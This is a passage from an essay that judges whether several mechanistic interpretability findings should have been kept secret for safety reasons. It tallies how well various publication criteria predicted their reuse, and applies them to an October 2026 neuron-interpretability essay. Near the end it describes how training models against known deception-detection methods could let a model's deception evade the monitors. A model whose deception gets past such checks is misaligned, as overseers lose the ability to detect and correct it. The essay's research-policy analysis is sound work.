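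Researchers got the sparse coding scheme, in the form of sparse autoencoders, but no tenfold saving followed. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how the early excitement faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams found different features in the same model, many features were vaguer than their labels, and they generally worked no better than simpler methods for practical tasks such as lie detection. A discussion on Latent Space, an AI engineering podcast, covered a similar problem, which is that classifiers trained directly on a model's activations sometimes detect hallucinations, harmful intent or personal data better than classifiers trained on autoencoder features.

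The footnote has proved largely accurate. The main prediction is harder to judge because it was about a breakthrough that has not happened. A researcher who withheld the early work on superposition would have been guarding against a gain that has not come. For superposition, too, the answer is "no" for now.

Adding the two cases changes which criteria look good:

| Criterion | Right out of the first six | Right out of all eight |
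|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 3 | 5 |
| Type | 1 | 2 |
| Direct help | 4 | 6 |
| Control | 5 | 5 |
| Breadth | 3 | 4 |
| Always advise caution | 4 | 4 |
| Never advise caution | 2 | 4 |

The control rules lose their lead because they would have advised caution about both comparison cases, which explained something without offering control over it. But a "yes" for massive activations would put the control rules ahead again, six to five. Eight cases are too few to rank the criteria confidently. A random sample of findings would also contain many more that nobody used, and those would count heavily against any criterion that often advises caution.

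### What the reused findings had in common

Plain descriptions were reused at least as much as foundational results, if not more. Outlier features and attention sinks had the largest uses, and both began as observations about where unusually large numbers appear. Engineers were using sinks about a year before researchers could explain them well. Induction heads came with a detailed account of a mechanism, but their influence on later models is much harder to find. Superposition is probably the most foundational result of all, but it is not known to have made any model more efficient.

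A better explanation is that the most useful findings answered questions engineers already had. People were trying to learn why large models failed in 8 bits, why sliding windows produced nonsense, and why state space models were worse at language than they should have been. The finding about massive activations came when several remedies were already available. To predict reuse, a researcher could therefore ask whether anyone is stuck on a problem the finding would explain, without having to judge how deep the finding is. This pattern comes from only a handful of cases, though, and foundational work may take longer to become useful.

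Nanda's question about direct help is close to this, which may be why it does well. It gives the right answer for attention sinks and retrieval heads, but that takes little foresight because the papers reporting them already described a use. Xiao and colleagues presented StreamingLLM in the same paper as the sink, and Wu and colleagues suggested cache compression before two of them helped build DuoAttention. The question would probably have failed for *BERT Busters*, where the researchers had no such use in mind, and nobody can say how it would have done for induction heads. It therefore works best for people who want the efficiency gain and would have no reason to hold the result back.

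Steering has so far mattered less for capabilities, as expected under the control rules, but probably for a different reason. Developers can already change a model's behaviour with an instruction, and steering rarely works better, so the expectation would have been right even if control had nothing to do with safety.

Steering research could raise capabilities considerably if developers learn to steer training as well as finished models. Goodfire's essay on intentional design compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, which acts without checking its results as it goes, and proposes looking inside the model during training and correcting it. A rule that treats control as the safer kind of work would not account for that gain.

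The results also cast doubt on whether choosing a modest venue limits the audience. OpenAI cited Miller's blog post when it introduced its sink term, and Meta's researchers drew inspiration for SpinQuant from an informal web post by Anthropic, though neither post had been through a conference.

### Who would have followed the advice

Only two of the six findings came from people mainly concerned with AI safety. One was induction heads, which Anthropic's researchers described in March 2022, about three months before Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed the first of the criteria. The other was activation steering, which Turner and colleagues published in 2023. It is the only finding of the six whose discoverers were likely to have followed the debate, and most of the criteria would have favored going ahead with it.

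The other findings came from academic researchers and engineers, several of whom wanted efficient models. Dettmers or Xiao would have seen a warning that a result might make language models cheaper as a point in its favour. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that most people in machine learning don't care about alignment and either want to improve capabilities or have career reasons to. They raised this as a reason to worry about readers, but it applies just as much to authors.

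Even safety-minded researchers may have mixed incentives. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one participant suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team felt pressure to produce work that would excite colleagues who build models. Another thought the team chose its research freely and that the company influenced it mostly through hiring and culture. Participants also disagreed about how many engineers read this research. One offered to bet that Chris Olah's interpretability articles would appear in a top-ten reading list from a survey of good machine learning engineers, and another put the odds at about four to one against. They don't seem to have settled the question. The findings still reached engineers more easily than the advice about publishing them did.

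### How long secrecy could have delayed each use

Withholding a finding delays its use only until someone else makes the same discovery. Suppose n other groups could find it, each at a rate of r per year. If they work independently, the expected delay in years is

1 / (n × r)

A group with a 50 percent chance of finding the result within a year has a rate of 0.69 per year. The expected delay is about 17 months with one such group and about three and a half months with five. Nobody knows the number of groups (n) or the rate per group (r) for a real finding, but near-simultaneous discoveries suggest that n times r is large.

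| Finding withheld | Alternative route to the same use | Probable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier features (*BERT Busters*) | Bondarenko and colleagues, four months later | Up to 4 months |
| Attention sinks | Han and colleagues, one month earlier | A few weeks |
| Retrieval heads | FastGen already sorted heads by what they attend to | Up to 6 months |
| Massive activations | Registers and Miller's formula, both in 2023 | Little or none |
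| Induction heads | Older recall tests, comparisons of errors on real text | Up to a year for H3, less for Mamba |
| Activation steering | Li and colleagues, the same year | A few months, with little use to delay |

These are rough guesses that assume only the named paper was withheld. The delays would be much longer if every group capable of making a discovery kept it private. A norm of withholding among safety researchers alone would not delay the findings on outliers or sinks that much, because the competing groups were mostly engineers trying to fix a broken model.

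The delay from withholding a finding also depends on whether anyone needs it yet. Withholding the 2019 observation that some heads attend to uninformative tokens would probably have made no difference, because nobody needed a cache method based on it until 2023.

One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post estimated that publication norms could change the speed of capability progress by around 10 percent. Over five years, that would be six months of progress across the whole field. The effects in the six cases are far smaller. Delaying one compression method by a few months makes some models more expensive to run during that time, while work on data, training and hardware continues. Norms could have larger effects through findings known only inside a company, or through a single breakthrough of the kind Hobbhahn and Chan feared, but neither appears in the public record.

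### What safety research would have lost

Keeping a finding secret hinders safety researchers if they would use it too. Outlier features and attention sinks have helped engineers considerably more than safety researchers. Engineers got more efficient inference and, from sinks, a component of several released models. Safety researchers got an explanation of the repeated-word failure, a defence against prompt injection and a better understanding of why some dimensions are special.

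The balance is better for steering and probes. Detecting personal data at Rakuten and reducing hallucinations in Gemma are useful for safety, even if reducing hallucinations also makes a better product. Participants in the H3 discussion recalled an earlier example, Li and colleagues' method for making models more truthful, which was inspired by research on a small network trained to play the board game Othello. They also suggested that earlier work on locating facts inside a model had led to a method for editing them. The Othello research would have looked as niche as modular addition, so a result that seems niche for both safety and capabilities can still turn out to help one of them.

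Secrecy could hurt safety research more than engineering because fewer people do safety research. If each group rediscovered a given finding at a rate of 0.2 times a year, twenty engineering groups would take three months on average, and two safety groups working alone would take two and a half years. Safety researchers would wait only the three months if the engineers published, but could fall far behind if the engineers kept the finding as a trade secret. The trusted networks that Soares and others proposed would spare their members most of this delay, but not academics and newcomers outside them.

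Stephen Casper wrote in Hobbhahn and Chan's post that methods that make networks more interpretable usually make them somewhat less capable, and that much of mechanistic interpretability might matter little to engineers either way. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and which safety researchers helped develop, was already changing the world. On the evidence since then, Casper was right about the relative size of the effects. For five of the six findings, a delay of a few months at most does not seem worth losing the safety uses and outside criticism that publication brings. The case of induction heads is closer, because the possible delay was longer and the safety benefits are mostly indirect, but the delay would have affected H3 far more than the hybrids companies use today.

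### Applying the criteria to a result from October 2026

The criteria conflict on a recent result whose uses nobody knows yet. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It argues that superposition was mostly a misreading of the evidence and that researchers can already understand most individual neurons, the units inside a network's feed-forward layers.

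Cammarata re-examined a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model Google released in 2014. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote had presented the neuron as a mixture of unrelated concepts because it responded to both cats and cars. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. A revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

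The essay calls this general process recursive generalization. A neuron starts by responding to one pattern and comes to respond to related ones during training. One language neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who looked only at the final list of examples could easily conclude that the neuron responded to several unrelated patterns.

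The numbers are preliminary. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes an estimate that about 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A pole is one direction of a neuron's response, since the same neuron can react positively to one thing and negatively to another. The Hindustan Times reported that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, but the uncertainty over what counts as one meaning is much larger. Mowshowitz also warns against treating 1.7 and 90 percent as before and after measurements of the same thing.

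IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely and did not significantly change the outlook for interpretability. Nanda also worries that understanding most of what each neuron does would not guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to a dangerous plan in combination with another. Some OpenAI employees, by contrast, called the essay a historic moment.

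Here is what the criteria would advise if Cammarata had asked beforehand:

| Criterion | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Publish | The essay changes no model |
| Type | Show it to a few trusted people first | It is a claim about how networks in general work |
| Direct help | Publish | It gives engineers no method for building a better model |
| Control | Be cautious | It offers understanding without a reliable way to change a model |
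| Breadth | Be cautious | It covers both image and language models, and AI tools can use the approach |
| Close research near the frontier (Soares) | Depends on whether the claim is true | Success would bring interpretability much closer to mattering |
| Publish by default | Publish | Others can check and build on it |

The press coverage was about whether the essay was right and how much it mattered. There doesn't seem to have been much argument about whether Goodfire should have released it. That was a change from 2023, when two papers on experimental architectures were enough to start a dispute about secrecy.

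Publishing was probably the right decision. The idea is simply to look harder for what a neuron's examples have in common, and other companies have the models and AI tools to try it. If Cammarata is right, the tenfold saving that Hobbhahn and Chan warned about is also less likely, because it depended on understanding a kind of packing that might hardly exist. The finding doesn't obviously solve an existing engineering problem, in the way that finding outliers did for 8-bit arithmetic. It might help developers identify neurons they don't need for a task, but they can already test that by deleting them.

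A tool that labelled every neuron reliably would be a harder case. In the comments on the 2023 proposal, someone asked whether to publish a tool that could explain every circuit in a network in plain language. A defender of openness found the answer unclear, because the main reason to publish is to speed up interpretability, and such a tool would essentially have solved it already. Hobbhahn and Chan also worried about what they called leaking the alignment test set. Developers who can see how others look for deception might train their models against those methods, which would then miss any deception that survived. This could become a practical problem for Goodfire, which published the essay and wants to use interpretability during training. Cammarata has promised a companion paper with more detail on Kimi K3, a model with trillions of parameters, and deciding how much of the labelling system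 to release with that paper will require more thought than publishing the essay did.
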